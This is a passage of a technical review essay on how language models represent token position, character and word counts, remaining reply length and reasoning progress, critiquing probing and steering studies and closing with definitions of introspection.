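Ruscio and colleagues start from the softmax. Suppose every score depends only on distance, so that the score between tokens i and j is f(i − j). Numbering the first token 0, the weight that token i gives to token j is

e^f(i − j) / Z, where Z = e^f(0) + e^f(1) + … + e^f(i).

The numerator depends on distance alone, but the total Z has i + 1 terms. If scores fall by 0.1 per token of distance, a token's attention weight on itself is 100% at position 0, 24% at position 4, 9.6% at position 49 and 9.5% at position 5,999. The weight tracks position well for a few dozen tokens and then almost stops changing. If scores were the same at every distance, the weight would be 1/(i + 1) at every position, which is the uniform case behind the count from BOS. A head's weights determine what attention adds to the residual stream, and later layers compute their queries and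 keys from that stream.

A token's distance from a fixed first token also gives its index. Setting j = 0 in the RoPE formula leaves terms of the form a·b·cos(α − β + iθ), so the angle for each pair of coordinates grows by θ with each token. BOS is a good reference point because its activation is the same in every text, which Ruscio and colleagues confirmed on eight prompts with Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B.

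Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE*, use such a head in a proof. By comparing a query's angle with the fixed angle of BOS, their network can compute the remainder when i is divided by a chosen number, and so whether i is even or odd. The construction needs angles that repeat exactly after a whole number of tokens, which conventional RoPE angles never do. When they trained small transformers to recognise strings of even length, models with repeating angles generalised to strings longer than those in training, but models with conventional RoPE didn't, at any rotation speeds they tried. The experiment suggests that ordinary training doesn't easily produce this mechanism. They conjecture that attention sinks on BOS may exist partly to make the comparison with its angle possible.

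### Measuring the leak

Ruscio and colleagues call any trace of absolute position in a RoPE model's attention "leakage". They measured it in several Llama 3 models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Mistral-7B, mostly on 64 Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens. For each attention head, they sampled 4,000 pairs of tokens and fitted two regressions to their attention scores. The first has a separate parameter for every distance between tokens, so it can fit any average pattern that RoPE produces. The second adds the tokens' positions, i and j. Their measure, ΔR², is the extra share of the variation in scores that the second regression explains.

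This measures attention and doesn't show how accurately a probe could read the index from an activation. The second regression is also limited. Once the distance is fixed, i determines j, so the regression adds only a linear trend. It detects whether scores between tokens a fixed distance apart, such as five, rise or fall steadily as the pair moves along the text. It would only partly capture a signal that changes like 1/i.

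ΔR² averaged over heads was between 0.012 and 0.018 depending on the model, though one Mistral head reached 0.24. ΔR² was far higher at the start of a text. Ruscio and colleagues also removed the causal mask without retraining, so that each token could attend in both directions and every softmax sum had the same number of terms.

| Position of the attending token | Llama-3.2-3B, with mask | Llama-3.2-3B, no mask | Qwen-2.5-3B, with mask | Qwen-2.5-3B, no mask |
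| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–4 | 0.296 | 0.114 | 0.254 | 0.050 |
| 5–11 | 0.080 | 0.090 | 0.065 | 0.015 |
| 12–24 | 0.032 | 0.036 | 0.027 | 0.005 |
| 25–49 | 0.016 | 0.018 | 0.016 | 0.003 |
| 50–99 | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.002 |
| 100–199 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| 200–255 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.001 |

With the mask in place, absolute position explains an extra 25–30% of the variation among the first five tokens and 0.3% beyond token 200. The larger figure may reflect little more than whether a token comes first. Five tokens form only 15 pairs, and 5 of those include the first token, which gets unusual scores because it is an attention sink.

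In Qwen, removing the mask cuts the leakage by two thirds or more at every stage. In Llama, removing it makes a large difference only for the first five tokens, and between tokens 5 and 49 the leakage is slightly higher without the mask.

Ruscio and colleagues credit the mask with whatever disappears and the activations with whatever remains. Their paper supports three different estimates of the mask's share, and they don't agree:

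| Model | All heads pooled | First five tokens only | Average of the layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64% | 62% | 38% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 91% | 80% | 79% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 49% | 34% |

The middle column covers different tokens, so its figures can differ from the others. The other two columns can't both be right for the same measurements. In Llama, between 50% and 70% of the original leakage remains without the mask in every layer, so the share remaining over all layers can't be 36%. The two calculations may have used different samples of token pairs, but Ruscio and colleagues don't address the discrepancy. For Mistral, whether the mask or the activations matter more depends on which column is right.

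The split into "mask" and "activation" shares has a deeper problem too. The paper defines the regression on attention scores before the softmax, and the total Z enters only afterwards. If the measurements follow that definition, removing the mask can't have lowered the leakage by changing Z in the same layer. It must have changed the activations arriving from earlier layers, so the two shares are parts of the same route. Ruscio and colleagues do say that adding the shares is an assumption, and that the weights were trained with the mask on. I trust the finding that RoPE attention depends on absolute position, but I put little weight on the percentages.

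This also weakens the estimate that 18% of the leakage in Llama-3.2-1B comes through the activations, which makes it harder to judge whether the 3% drop from deleting the best position direction is small. Ruscio and colleagues also switched off the 10% of heads that attend most to the first token. This lowered the leakage by 8%, less than half the drop from switching off the same number of random heads. Neither targeted deletion revealed a place where the signal is concentrated.

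BOS accounts for some of the leakage. In Llama-3.2-3B with the mask removed, replacing the BOS embedding with that of a random token cut the leakage at the first five tokens from 0.115 to 0.068, or 40%. But replacing the first token's activation at every layer with an average from the middle of the same text raised the leakage to 0.147. Ruscio and colleagues attribute the rise to the loss of a vector that is normally the same in every text. Removing the mask also complicates the test, because the first token can then attend to the rest of the text and its activation no longer depends only on BOS. The 40% figure therefore applies only to the first five tokens in one model, run without the mask it was trained with.

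### The same distortion in larger models

Kim, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a simpler measurement in *Behind RoPE*. They had proved that the causal mask favours recent tokens even in a network without parameters, and they tested whether this effect survives alongside RoPE. They ran Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4 and Qwen3-8B on 1,000 web texts of 1,024 tokens and averaged the attention scores for each pair of positions over texts and heads. If RoPE were the only source of positional information, all pairs ten tokens apart would have about the same average. They subtracted the average for each distance and examined the remaining differences.

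The remainder was roughly between −1 and 1, against typical scores between −10 and 10. This is a tenth of the range, but a difference of 1 in score changes the ratio of two tokens' weights by a factor of 2.7. The distortion falls unevenly on the first few tokens. Averaging over heads may also hide larger distortions in some of them.

In all three models the pattern was missing from the first layer and present afterwards, as the RoPE formula predicts, because the first layer's queries and keys come from token vectors that attention hasn't yet mixed. The pattern is in the scores before the softmax, so the total Z in the same layer can't have produced it. The activations that the later layers receive must therefore differ with position. Compared with the mask shares, this is better evidence that a RoPE model's residual stream carries absolute position, although it doesn't show how precisely.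 In Kim and colleagues' simulation of a network with RoPE and no parameters, the pattern appeared only when the mask was present.

They conclude that RoPE models rely on position from the mask as well as from RoPE. Their measurement shows only that the scores differ, and they leave open whether this affects performance.

The evidence that RoPE models use order is stronger for items in a list. *Shifting Mechanisms* applied its copied-activation test to 22 open models on 29 tasks. After a copy, a model's answer could follow the item's place in the list, the item's name or a pointer to the answer. Place was the most common in all 13 models with ordinary RoPE, reaching 65% in Qwen2.5-72B. It was not the most common in any of the nine models that vary their encoding between layers, and it was 22% in the smallest Gemma 4 model. Like the list probes, though, this test provides little evidence about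 the token index.

### RoPE without a causal mask

Encoders have no causal mask, so they show how much position information RoPE alone leaves in the activations. In Lequeu and colleagues' encoders, a linear probe predicted the token index almost perfectly with learned position vectors, but its R² never passed 0.32 with RoPE. It reached 0.50 on an encoder that, like T5, adds a learned number to each attention score according to distance. An encoder can get some absolute position from relative signals because a token near the start of a text has few neighbours on one side.

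Their other probes suggest that the RoPE encoder does represent some positional information. A probe for a token's position within its sentence reached an R² of 0.73, while a probe for its sentence number did as badly as the one for its index, with an R² of at most 0.30. Full stops and sentence structure provide nearby landmarks, and distances within a sentence are short. The start of the document is a landmark too, but the encoder's activations apparently contain little information about a token's distance from it.

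Image models give a similar result. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and processes them like tokens, without a causal mask. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) analysed such models with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few recurring features. Models with absolute encodings had about 20 features that marked a patch's row or column. Moving these features between patches lowered image classification accuracy by 24 to 31 percentage points. Models with RoPE had no comparable features and recomputed position inside attention at every layer.

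A probe might still detect position information in a model where no such features were found. Even in the models with absolute encodings, deleting the 20 features left much of the position information in place. Once the researchers restored the part of the activation that the autoencoder had missed, a probe for the exact position recovered to between 57% and 93%.

These results make it likely that RoPE puts little of the token index into the residual stream, and that most of the position information in a chat model's activations comes from the causal mask. The encoders were small and were trained on a different task, so a direct comparison would require training the same RoPE model with and without the mask.

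### Several thousand tokens in

Nobody seems to have published a probe that reads the token index from a RoPE decoder several thousand tokens into a text. Ruscio and colleagues' longest inputs had 768 tokens, and Kim and colleagues' had 1,024.

Token position can be decoded accurately from activations near the start of a reply. In *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025) had Llama-2-7B, a RoPE model, shorten single sentences. They trained a nonlinear probe to predict how many tokens of the summary the model had produced. Using the output of attention in the second layer, the probe reached an R² between 0.95 and 0.99, depending on the prompt. For 20-token summaries, that would be a typical error of about one token.

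The probe did almost as well on the first layer's attention output, with an R² of 0.94 to 0.98. After the network added that output to the token's own vector, R² fell to between 0.00 and 0.11. The sum still contained the count, but the much stronger signal from the word's identity hid it. One layer later, R² for the sum rose to between 0.90 and 0.94. Haviv and colleagues' probes on a model without positional encodings likewise failed after the first layer and succeeded a few layers later.

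The step count restarts with each reply, and every prompt ended with the same few words just before the summary, so attention had a clear reference point nearby. These results suggest that a RoPE model can keep a good count over tens of tokens, but they don't show whether it can do so over thousands.

The leakage measurements suggest a weaker signal in long texts. Ruscio and colleagues found that ΔR² in the early layers of Llama-3.2-1B stayed level up to 80 tokens, then fell in proportion to the text's length to the power −0.52. If that trend held to 6,000 tokens, the leakage would be about a tenth of its level at 80. Ruscio and colleagues attribute the decline to the softmax total settling toward a limit, as it does in the example where scores fall with distance. Once a head's total has settled, the head contributes no information about whether a token is number 6,000 or 6,100.

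The clock hands that measure distance to BOS keep turning throughout the text. Wu, Du and Peng (*RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, 2026) calculate their speeds for a typical attention head with Llama 3's settings. Over 32,768 tokens, the fastest of the 64 hands makes 5,215 turns and the slowest about a hundredth of one. A hand that turns about once over the whole text points somewhere different at every token, but it moves only 1.1 degrees in 100 tokens, which changes its term in the score by at most 2% of a·b, the product of the two lengths. The fastest hand moves 57 degrees per token, so it easily tells neighbouring tokens apart, but it returns to nearly the same angle about every 6 tokens.

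Together, the rotation angles specify a token's index exactly, as hour and minute hands specify a time. But an attention head adds the contributions of all the angles into a single score, and those from the fast-rotating angles then behave like noise. Wu and colleagues prove, under stated conditions, that a given comparison between two keys works only up to a maximum text length. Beyond it, either the order of the two scores flips too often as the keys' distance changes, or a shift of one token barely moves the score. In *RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably*, Du, Harris and colleagues (2026) had proved a related result, that RoPE attention becomes no more likely to favour near positions than much farther ones as texts grow.

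Wu and colleagues also found signs that these limits matter in practice. They strengthened or weakened the fast-rotating components in selected heads of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, depending on which failure seemed more likely for a task. Accuracy rose in nearly two thirds of 49 task settings, by up to 20 points for Qwen and 25 for Llama. Some of the gain is due to chance, because they tried several adjustments for each setting and reported the best one, chosen and scored on the same examples.

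A RoPE model might still be able to represent a precise index at token 6,000, because these limits apply to one attention score in one head. A network with hundreds of heads could use different rotation frequencies in different heads and combine their outputs in its feed-forward layers. Training might produce such a mechanism if it helped predict text.

A probe on long inputs would settle how precise the index is, and RoPE makes it easy to find out where the index comes from. Because the software assigns position numbers, an experimenter can number BOS 0 and the next token 1,001 instead of 1. RoPE's rotations then place every later token 1,000 positions further from BOS, but each softmax still covers the same number of tokens. If the probe's estimates rose by about 1,000, the index would come from the distance to BOS; if they hardly changed, it would come from the number of tokens that attention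 averages over.

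## Counts of words, characters and remaining output

Positional encodings work in tokens, but the length of text is often set in words or characters. A user may ask for a ten-word sentence, and many old emails break each line at a fixed number of characters. Positional encodings don't supply a count of words or characters, so if the activations contain one, the network must have computed it. Users may also want to know how much of a reply is left, but the activations can contain only a forecast of that. A probe that seems to detect a count may instead be detecting content that correlates with it, such as phrases that usually come near the end of an answer.

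### Which word this is

Nanda started from a puzzle about a known circuit in GPT-2 Small that handles sentences with two names. Some of the circuit's attention heads pass on whether a name came first or second. This signal still worked when researchers copied it between sentences with the names at different token positions, so it couldn't have been a token index.

Nanda tested whether the model tracks word position in general, using prompts with a fixed opening of about 19 tokens followed by seven unrelated words of one, two or three tokens each. The fourth word could therefore end anywhere from 4 to 12 tokens after the opening. A linear classifier predicted each word's place among the seven from the activation after layer 3 at the word's last token. The test prompts used words that did not appear in the training prompts.

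Among tokens with the same index, the classifier's guesses were clearly skewed toward the correct word. The effect was strong for early words and much weaker for later ones.

Nanda didn't record the classifier's accuracy, which would have been hard to interpret on its own because the token index already predicts the word fairly well in these prompts. Given how Nanda drew the word lengths, the best guess from the index is right 55% of the time, compared with 14% for a blind guess. Only the comparison at equal index can therefore show whether the classifier uses information other than the index.

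Nanda points out a flaw even in that comparison. GPT-2's tokens show where words begin, since the first token of a word starts with a space. If a word's last token starts with a space, it is the word's only token, which makes it more likely that several short words came before it. For example, the fourth token after the opening ends the third or a later word 44% of the time if it starts with a space, and 14% if it doesn't. A classifier could combine this clue with the index without any count of words. Nanda also didn't test whether the model uses the signal.

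Nanda guesses that the mechanism is a head that gives the last full stop an attention score of 3, each token that starts a word a score of 1, and everything else no weight. The words' share of the attention would be 12%, 21% and 29% after one, two and three words, but would grow by only half a percentage point between the 30th and 31st words. If this is right, a model might represent "third word of the fifth sentence" but not "word 98".

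### Characters since the last line break

Much better evidence comes from Anthropic's *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line. The researchers replaced the line breaks in ordinary prose so that no line was longer than a chosen width between 15 and 150 characters. By the third line of a text, the model predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability.

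To know when to break a line, a model needs three numbers that its input doesn't state: the number of characters already on the line, the line width and the length of the next word. In one test prompt, the width is 50 and the current line has 42 characters. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten more with its space and full stop, which would bring the line to 52, so the model should break the line first.

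A linear probe on the activations after layer 1 predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985. Gurnee and colleagues caution that this doesn't mean the model represents the count along a single line. They averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150, as other researchers do for each token position to compute positional vectors. Six directions accounted for 95% of the variation among the 150 averages, which traced a twisting curve that looked like a helix in the first three directions.

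One advantage of a curve over a straight line is that it can bend through several dimensions and so keep neighbouring counts apart at similar vector lengths. Along a line, keeping 150 counts distinguishable would require the vector for 150 to be much longer than the vector for 1, and layer normalization removes most differences in length.

A curve also lets the network compare two counts with a dot product. The model stores the line width at the line-break tokens, on a similar curve. Simplify both curves to a circle, with the count c at angle φc and the width w at angle φw. The dot product of the two vectors is

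cos(φ(w − c)),

which is largest when the count equals the width. An attention head can rotate one of the vectors by a further angle φε, which gives

cos(φ(w − c − ε)).

This is largest when ε characters remain. On a straight line the dot product would be c × w, which just grows with both numbers and has no peak near the end of the line. (RoPE uses the same arithmetic for distances between tokens.)

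Gurnee and colleagues found heads that attend to the previous line break more strongly as the current line nears its limit. One head alone gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining, so the model combines several heads with different offsets. Later layers combine the number of characters remaining with the length of the word the model is about to predict. The two quantities lie along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't.

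They then tested in two ways whether the model uses the count. First, at one early layer, they deleted the directions that hold the curve. The loss rose sharply where the next token was a line break and little elsewhere. As a baseline, they deleted the same number of random directions.

Then they changed the count without changing the text. In the prompt with 42 characters, they subtracted the average activation for a count of 42 and added the average for a different count, at three neighbouring early layers and for the last two tokens. They kept the two counts consistent. Changing only the six directions was enough to switch the model's prediction between a line break and the next word. The words and the token index stayed the same, so neither can explain the switch. For this quantity, we can say that the state is a count and that the model uses it.

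The count is only approximate. A set of 150 classifiers, one per count, had a typical error of 5 characters, or about one token. The error comes from how the network computes the count. Some heads in the first layer attend to the last line break for a set number of tokens and then attend to recent text. A token averages about 4 characters, so if a head attends to the line break for 8 tokens, its output indicates a count of about 32 during that time and a higher count afterward. Each head also corrects for recent tokens that are longer or shorter than average. Five such heads together predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers reach 0.97. The network therefore starts from the number of tokens since the last line break and converts it into characters.

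Gurnee and colleagues used this mechanism to create an illusion. Listings of code changes use the string "@@" as a marker, and it may make sense to restart a line count there. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose shifted the attention of some counting heads away from the line break and disrupted the model's prediction. Of 180 two-character strings they tried in the same place, most had a moderate effect, and the few with a large effect were mostly code symbols. The illusion also occurred when prompts asked the model to compare the lengths of two texts, where its answers seemed to depend on the length after the "@@". So an error in an internal count can affect what the model says about length.

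### The same count in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeats the probing on 1,000 web documents with lines of up to 150 characters. Its tests of behaviour and of linear probes don't always agree:

| Model | Line breaks predicted correctly | Best probe R² | Layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.87 | 11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.85 | 5 |
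| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.72 | 6 |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.74 | 3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 64–75% (range for the Gemma-3 models) | 0.49 | 18 |
| GPT-2 | 12–20% (range for four sizes) | 0.36 | 6 |

The two Pythia models have almost the same probe score, but the larger one predicts line breaks nearly twice as well, so a readable count isn't enough for good line-break prediction. GPT-2's input contains each token's index almost exactly, yet its activations have the least readable character count. GPT-2 XL also predicted line breaks far worse than the much smaller Pythia-410m, which T-Tech attributes mainly to the training data.

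Gemma-3-4B is the opposite case. It does the task well, but a probe recovers the count poorly. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) finds that positions in this model form a smooth spiral only around layers 18 to 22. Positions are hard to tell apart in the early layers, but intervening there affects line breaking more.

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides the causal test for Llama-3.1-8B. A linear probe at layer 5 predicted character counts between 20 and 150 with an R² of 0.86 and a typical error of about 14 characters. Three directions accounted for 97% of the variation among the average activations, which again lay on a helix. Removing those three directions sharply increased the model's line-breaking error, while removing three random directions had little or no effect.

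They also tried to improve the count by training a small add-on to the network to pull the activations toward an ideal helix, without feedback on the model's predictions. The average line-breaking error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the task. But when they copied only the improved helix coordinates into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9. The training must therefore have improved something else as well, possibly the estimate of the line width, since the original model did worst when it had seen only one to three earlier lines.

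### Counting down to a target

If the line width is known, the text determines the number of characters left, which is the width minus the count so far. The text also determines the number of words left when a user asks for a ten-word sentence, as long as the model follows the instruction.

In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B prompts such as "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'". For targets under 11 words, nearly every sentence was exactly the right length. For 24-word targets, the median error was still under 4 words.

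To find where the model stores the target length, they took pairs of prompts with different target lengths and let the model write the start of the longer sentence. They then replaced the activation at the token "-word" with the one from the shorter-target prompt. The model now gave high probability to "telescope" at the point where the shorter sentence would end. This worked only from about layer 4 to layer 18, so later tokens must get the target length from "-word" by layer 18.

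Three attention heads in layer 18, which Dunefsky and colleagues call countdown heads, collect the information. One is most active early in the sentence, another in the middle and another at the end. Their combined output is largest just before the target.

The heads also work without a stated length. Dunefsky and colleagues gave the model two random strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters, followed by a third. The activations at the closing marks of the first two strings held the length. When the researchers replaced these with activations from the closing marks of strings of 10 to 24 characters, the model predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length. The heads' queries carry the current position and their keys carry the target length, on matching curves, as in the line-breaking heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

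This is good evidence that a model can have an internal estimate of how much output is left, and that the estimate affects when it stops. But these tasks come with a target, which most replies don't have.

### How many tokens are left in a reply

Without a target length, the remaining length of a reply can only be forecast. The forecast can jump up or down, and the same forecast can be too high for one continuation of the text and too low for another. The elapsed token count, by contrast, rises by exactly one per token and doesn't depend on how the reply continues.

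Merzouk and colleagues looked for such a forecast in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, on seven sets of prompts. They compared three ways to predict the number of tokens left. One always answers the median. The next is a countdown, which predicts the total length from the last activation of the prompt and then subtracts one for each token written. The last is a linear probe that reads the activation at every token but isn't told how many tokens have passed. These are the average errors in tokens for Llama-3.1-8B:

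| Prompts | Always the median | Countdown | Probe at each token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 70.2 | 44.0 | 36.6 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 151.2 | 123.3 | 109.9 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 61.1 | 60.9 | 50.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 172.5 | 123.3 | 123.6 |
| OpenThoughts (long reasoning) | 187.8 | 129.1 | 131.5 |
| Counting up to a number | 117.8 | 29.8 | 34.4 |
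| Counting down from a number | 117.8 | 4.8 | 4.4 |

Across the three models, the probe beat the median in all 20 combinations of model and prompts. It beat the countdown by more than a token in 13 and lost to it by more than a token in five. So on GSM8K the activations during the reply contain information that the countdown lacks, even though the countdown uses the exact elapsed count. On MMLU-Pro they add nothing for this model.

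Merzouk and colleagues' shuffled-label probes on GSM8K did little better than always guessing the median. One of them, trained on labels shuffled only within each reply, had an error of 67.6 tokens. That is the best possible score for a predictor that knows a reply's average remaining count but not the position within the reply, and it is less than 3 tokens better than guessing the median. Nearly all of the real probe's advantage therefore comes from tracking how the remaining count changes within a reply.

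The probe could be following an internal forecast, or it could be picking up signs in the text that the answer is ending. For example, a maths answer that has reached its final sum is nearly over, whether it took 80 tokens or 300. Merzouk and colleagues compared their probe with a predictor that used only the words, but only at the end of the prompt. A stronger control would give a predictor the number of tokens so far and the last few dozen words at every token. In Qwen3-4B, their probe on the token vectors before the first layer did much worse than one on all layers, so the current word can't be the whole explanation. The error fell mostly in the middle third of the network, but a network would probably also need its middle layers to recognise that an answer is ending.

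Part of the error is unavoidable because reply length varies even for the same prompt. When Merzouk and colleagues had Llama write ten replies to each GSM8K prompt, the lengths typically differed from the median by 30 to 35 tokens. Their probe at the end of the prompt was off by 42.3 tokens, so even a perfect reading of the model's state at that point couldn't have been very much more accurate.

They also left out replies that reached a limit of 1,024 tokens, which removed under 1% of the GSM8K replies but over 30% of those on OpenThoughts. The results don't show whether activations can be used to predict that a reply is about to run very long.

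### Whether the forecast transfers

If a probe has found a general signal for remaining length, it should also work on kinds of text it wasn't trained on. Probes trained on ordinary prompts beat the median baseline of a different dataset in 29 of 44 pairings. Probes trained on the two counting tasks did so in 2 of 28, and never when the new dataset was ordinary language. On MMLU-Pro, for example, the probe trained on counting up was off by 229 tokens, compared with 172 for the median baseline.

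Merzouk and colleagues explain that in the counting tasks a single feature of the prompt determines the length, so a probe can use any direction that correlates with that feature. Comparing the two tasks suggests that the probe trained on counting down may have simply learned to read the latest number. That would work very well when the model counts down, because the latest number shows how many are left, but terribly when it counts up, because a larger number means fewer are left. This probe had an error of 4 tokens on its own task and 184 on counting up, where always predicting the median gave an error of 118.

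This is the clearest case here of a probe predicting remaining length without finding anything like a sense of length. Transfer between ordinary datasets is better evidence for a shared signal, but it's inconsistent. Only 2 of the 6 probes trained on other ordinary datasets beat the baseline on GSM8K.

### The jump at "Wait"

Models that reason step by step sometimes write "Wait" and go back over their work. Merzouk and colleagues examined all 55 occurrences of "Wait" in Qwen3-4B's GSM8K replies. The probe's estimate of the remaining length rose by 73 tokens on average at these points, and it rose in 95% of cases. At comparable points in other replies, it fell by 0.7 tokens. Among nearly 8,000 kinds of token, "Wait" had the largest average effect on the estimate.

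An elapsed count can't do this, so the probe must read something else. It might be a forecast that the network revises after changing course. But Merzouk and colleagues caution that the probe may also have put weight on the word "Wait", because a lot of text usually followed that word in its training data. Their comparison tokens were matched for position in the reply but not for the word. Nearly all 55 cases came from the quarter of replies on which the probe was least accurate. In one of them, the estimate jumped from 71 to 277 when about 800 tokens remained, which was still far too low.

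Someone could test the word-based explanation by placing "Wait" where it signals no extra work, such as in a line of dialogue the model has to quote. If the estimate still jumped by 70 tokens, the probe would be responding to the word itself.

### Pushing on the forecast

Merzouk and colleagues also added the probe's direction to Llama's activations while it generated replies. At layer 24, the average GSM8K reply went from 227 tokens to 155 with the strongest downward steering they kept, and to 283 with the strongest upward steering. Reply length changed smoothly between these extremes.

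Steering had much less consistent effects at other layers. At layer 8, a moderate push that should have lengthened the replies made them about 17% shorter. At layer 16, the same push sent 67% of replies to the 1,024-token limit, compared with 0.5% normally. Merzouk and colleagues chose layer 24 and the range of strengths after seeing these results. They didn't check whether the steered answers were still correct. They also didn't test a random direction, and steering can't show that the model uses the direction on its own.

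### The fraction of the reasoning completed

Other researchers have probed for progress, the share of its reasoning that the model has completed. If m tokens have passed and r remain, progress is m / (m + r), so it combines a count of past tokens with a forecast of remaining ones.

Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025), in *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*, sampled maths solutions from two DeepSeek-R1 models, which mark where their reasoning begins and ends. They labelled each reasoning token with the fraction of the reasoning completed at that point, then fitted a linear regression to predict this fraction from the last layer's activations. A two-layer network did no better. The predicted progress usually climbed from 0 to 1 but dropped when the model began to check its answer by a second method. Words such as "wait", "hmm" and "again" were associated with falls in predicted progress, and "right",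 "so" and "okay" with rises.

The true fraction of the reply completed never falls, so a drop in the probe's estimate means either that the forecast of the total length has grown or that the probe responds to words that express hesitation. Eisenstadt and colleagues don't compare their probe with a simple elapsed count divided by a typical length.

Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, did make that comparison. They sorted tokens from about 25,000 maths problems into ten equal stages of progress. Linear probes picked the right stage 27% to 36% of the time, against 10% by chance, but only 13% to 25% of the time on reasoning longer than 16,000 tokens. On benchmark problems with shorter reasoning, the best probe for one model was off by 15.7 percentage points on average. Dividing the elapsed count by the average length for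 that kind of problem was off by 18.5. For another model the figures were 19.2 and 23.7. The probes therefore improve on a bare count only modestly, and Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues warn that their signal may partly reflect token position and expected length. (They also trained models to state their progress in words.)

They also measured how uncertain progress is by sampling eight continuations from the same partial solution. The resulting progress values differed from their average by 2.7 to 6.5 percentage points, depending on the model. These differences are well below the probes' errors, so random variation between continuations explains only part of those errors.

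Eisenstadt and colleagues cite steering as evidence that the model uses the signal. Adding the progress direction to the last layer's activations shortened the reasoning. With a limit of 512 tokens, steering raised the number of competition problems the 32-billion-parameter model solved from 36 to 100 out of 420, while a prompt asking for brevity raised it to 53. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, steering raised it only from 278 to 284, while the prompt raised it to 316. Most of the benefit of steering came from finishing within the limit.

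The place where they intervened weakens the argument. After the last layer, the network only has to turn the activation h into a score for each token, by multiplying it by a matrix U. Leaving aside the final normalization, adding α times the progress direction θ gives

U(h + αθ) = Uh + αUθ.

The term αUθ is the same at every step, so it raises the scores of some tokens and lowers those of others by the same amounts whatever the text contains. If it favours words that conclude an argument over words like "wait", the reasoning will get shorter even if no part of the network uses a progress estimate. Eisenstadt and colleagues chose the last layer so that the edit wouldn't change the values that later attention steps reuse. Because the edit leaves those values unchanged, the experiment can't show that any earlier computation depends on the direction.

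Reasoning models might also represent progress as a loop. In *The Progress Helix Tracks Reasoning Depth in Language Models* (2026), Rufail, Huang and colleagues examined activations of Llama-3, Gemma-2 and Qwen models on arithmetic and GSM8K. They report a path through a few dimensions that makes exactly one turn from the start of the reasoning to the end, whatever its length. Following such a path would require a forecast of the total length at every token, because the position on the loop depends on the fraction of the reasoning completed.

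The main measurement is weaker evidence for this than it sounds. Rufail and colleagues found that the strongest frequency in the activations was one cycle per chain of reasoning. But their analysis measures frequency over the finished chain, so any slow trend would also be strongest at one cycle per chain. For example, a plain count of elapsed tokens rises in a straight line from the first token to the last, and 61% of its variation is at that frequency.

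Their interventions test more directly whether the model uses the signal. Removing the attention heads that contributed most to it made the outputs much longer. Moving the activations along the helix faster or slower changed the output length, and accuracy peaked at 0.85 times the normal speed. But replacing the natural path with a perfectly regular one made the reasoning collapse. Rufail and colleagues attribute this to the same dimensions also encoding the numbers in the problem. Changing those dimensions may therefore alter the output length by disturbing the arithmetic.

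An experimenter could distinguish the two readings of progress by inserting a few hundred tokens of irrelevant text into a half-finished solution. A token count would increase by the length of the inserted text, while an estimate based on how much of the problem remains should hardly change.

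## What would make a statement about position a report of an internal state

A model's activations can carry a count, and that count can affect where a line breaks or a sentence stops. But if the same model outputs "about 6,000 tokens" deep in a chat, that answer may not depend on the count. Researchers disagree about how a statement must be linked to an internal state to qualify as introspection. Position is a good case for comparing their definitions because anyone can check the true answer without a language model.

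### Three definitions

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, proposed a lightweight definition of introspection. A self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism of the model and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. Their main example is sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks each token. At a low temperature, a Gemini model estimated that its temperature was "relatively low", citing the consistency of its recent responses. Comșa and Shanahan accept this as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature had affected the text, which in turn had affected the answer. They reject a Gemini model's account of how it wrote a poem, which included a claim to have read the poem aloud several times, because the model had most likely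 imitated the way human writers describe their work.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that a causal link between a state and a report isn't enough for introspection. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, then wakes them and shows them the thermometer. The person can now correctly report whether they have a fever, and the fever helped cause the report, but intuitively this isn't introspection. Song and colleagues instead require privileged access, meaning that the process behind the report must be "more reliable than any process with equal or lower computational cost" available to an outsider without special knowledge of the situation. A model's reports of its own sampling temperature fail this test, because another model that reads the same text can guess just as well. Hunger, the example in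 *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), would pass, since people can tell that they are hungry without observing their own behaviour.

A third definition concerns how the model produces the report. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, use the word introspection only for reports that are accurate and grounded. A report is grounded if it arises from the process it describes. As evidence of grounding, they look for computation that the report shares with the behaviour it describes.

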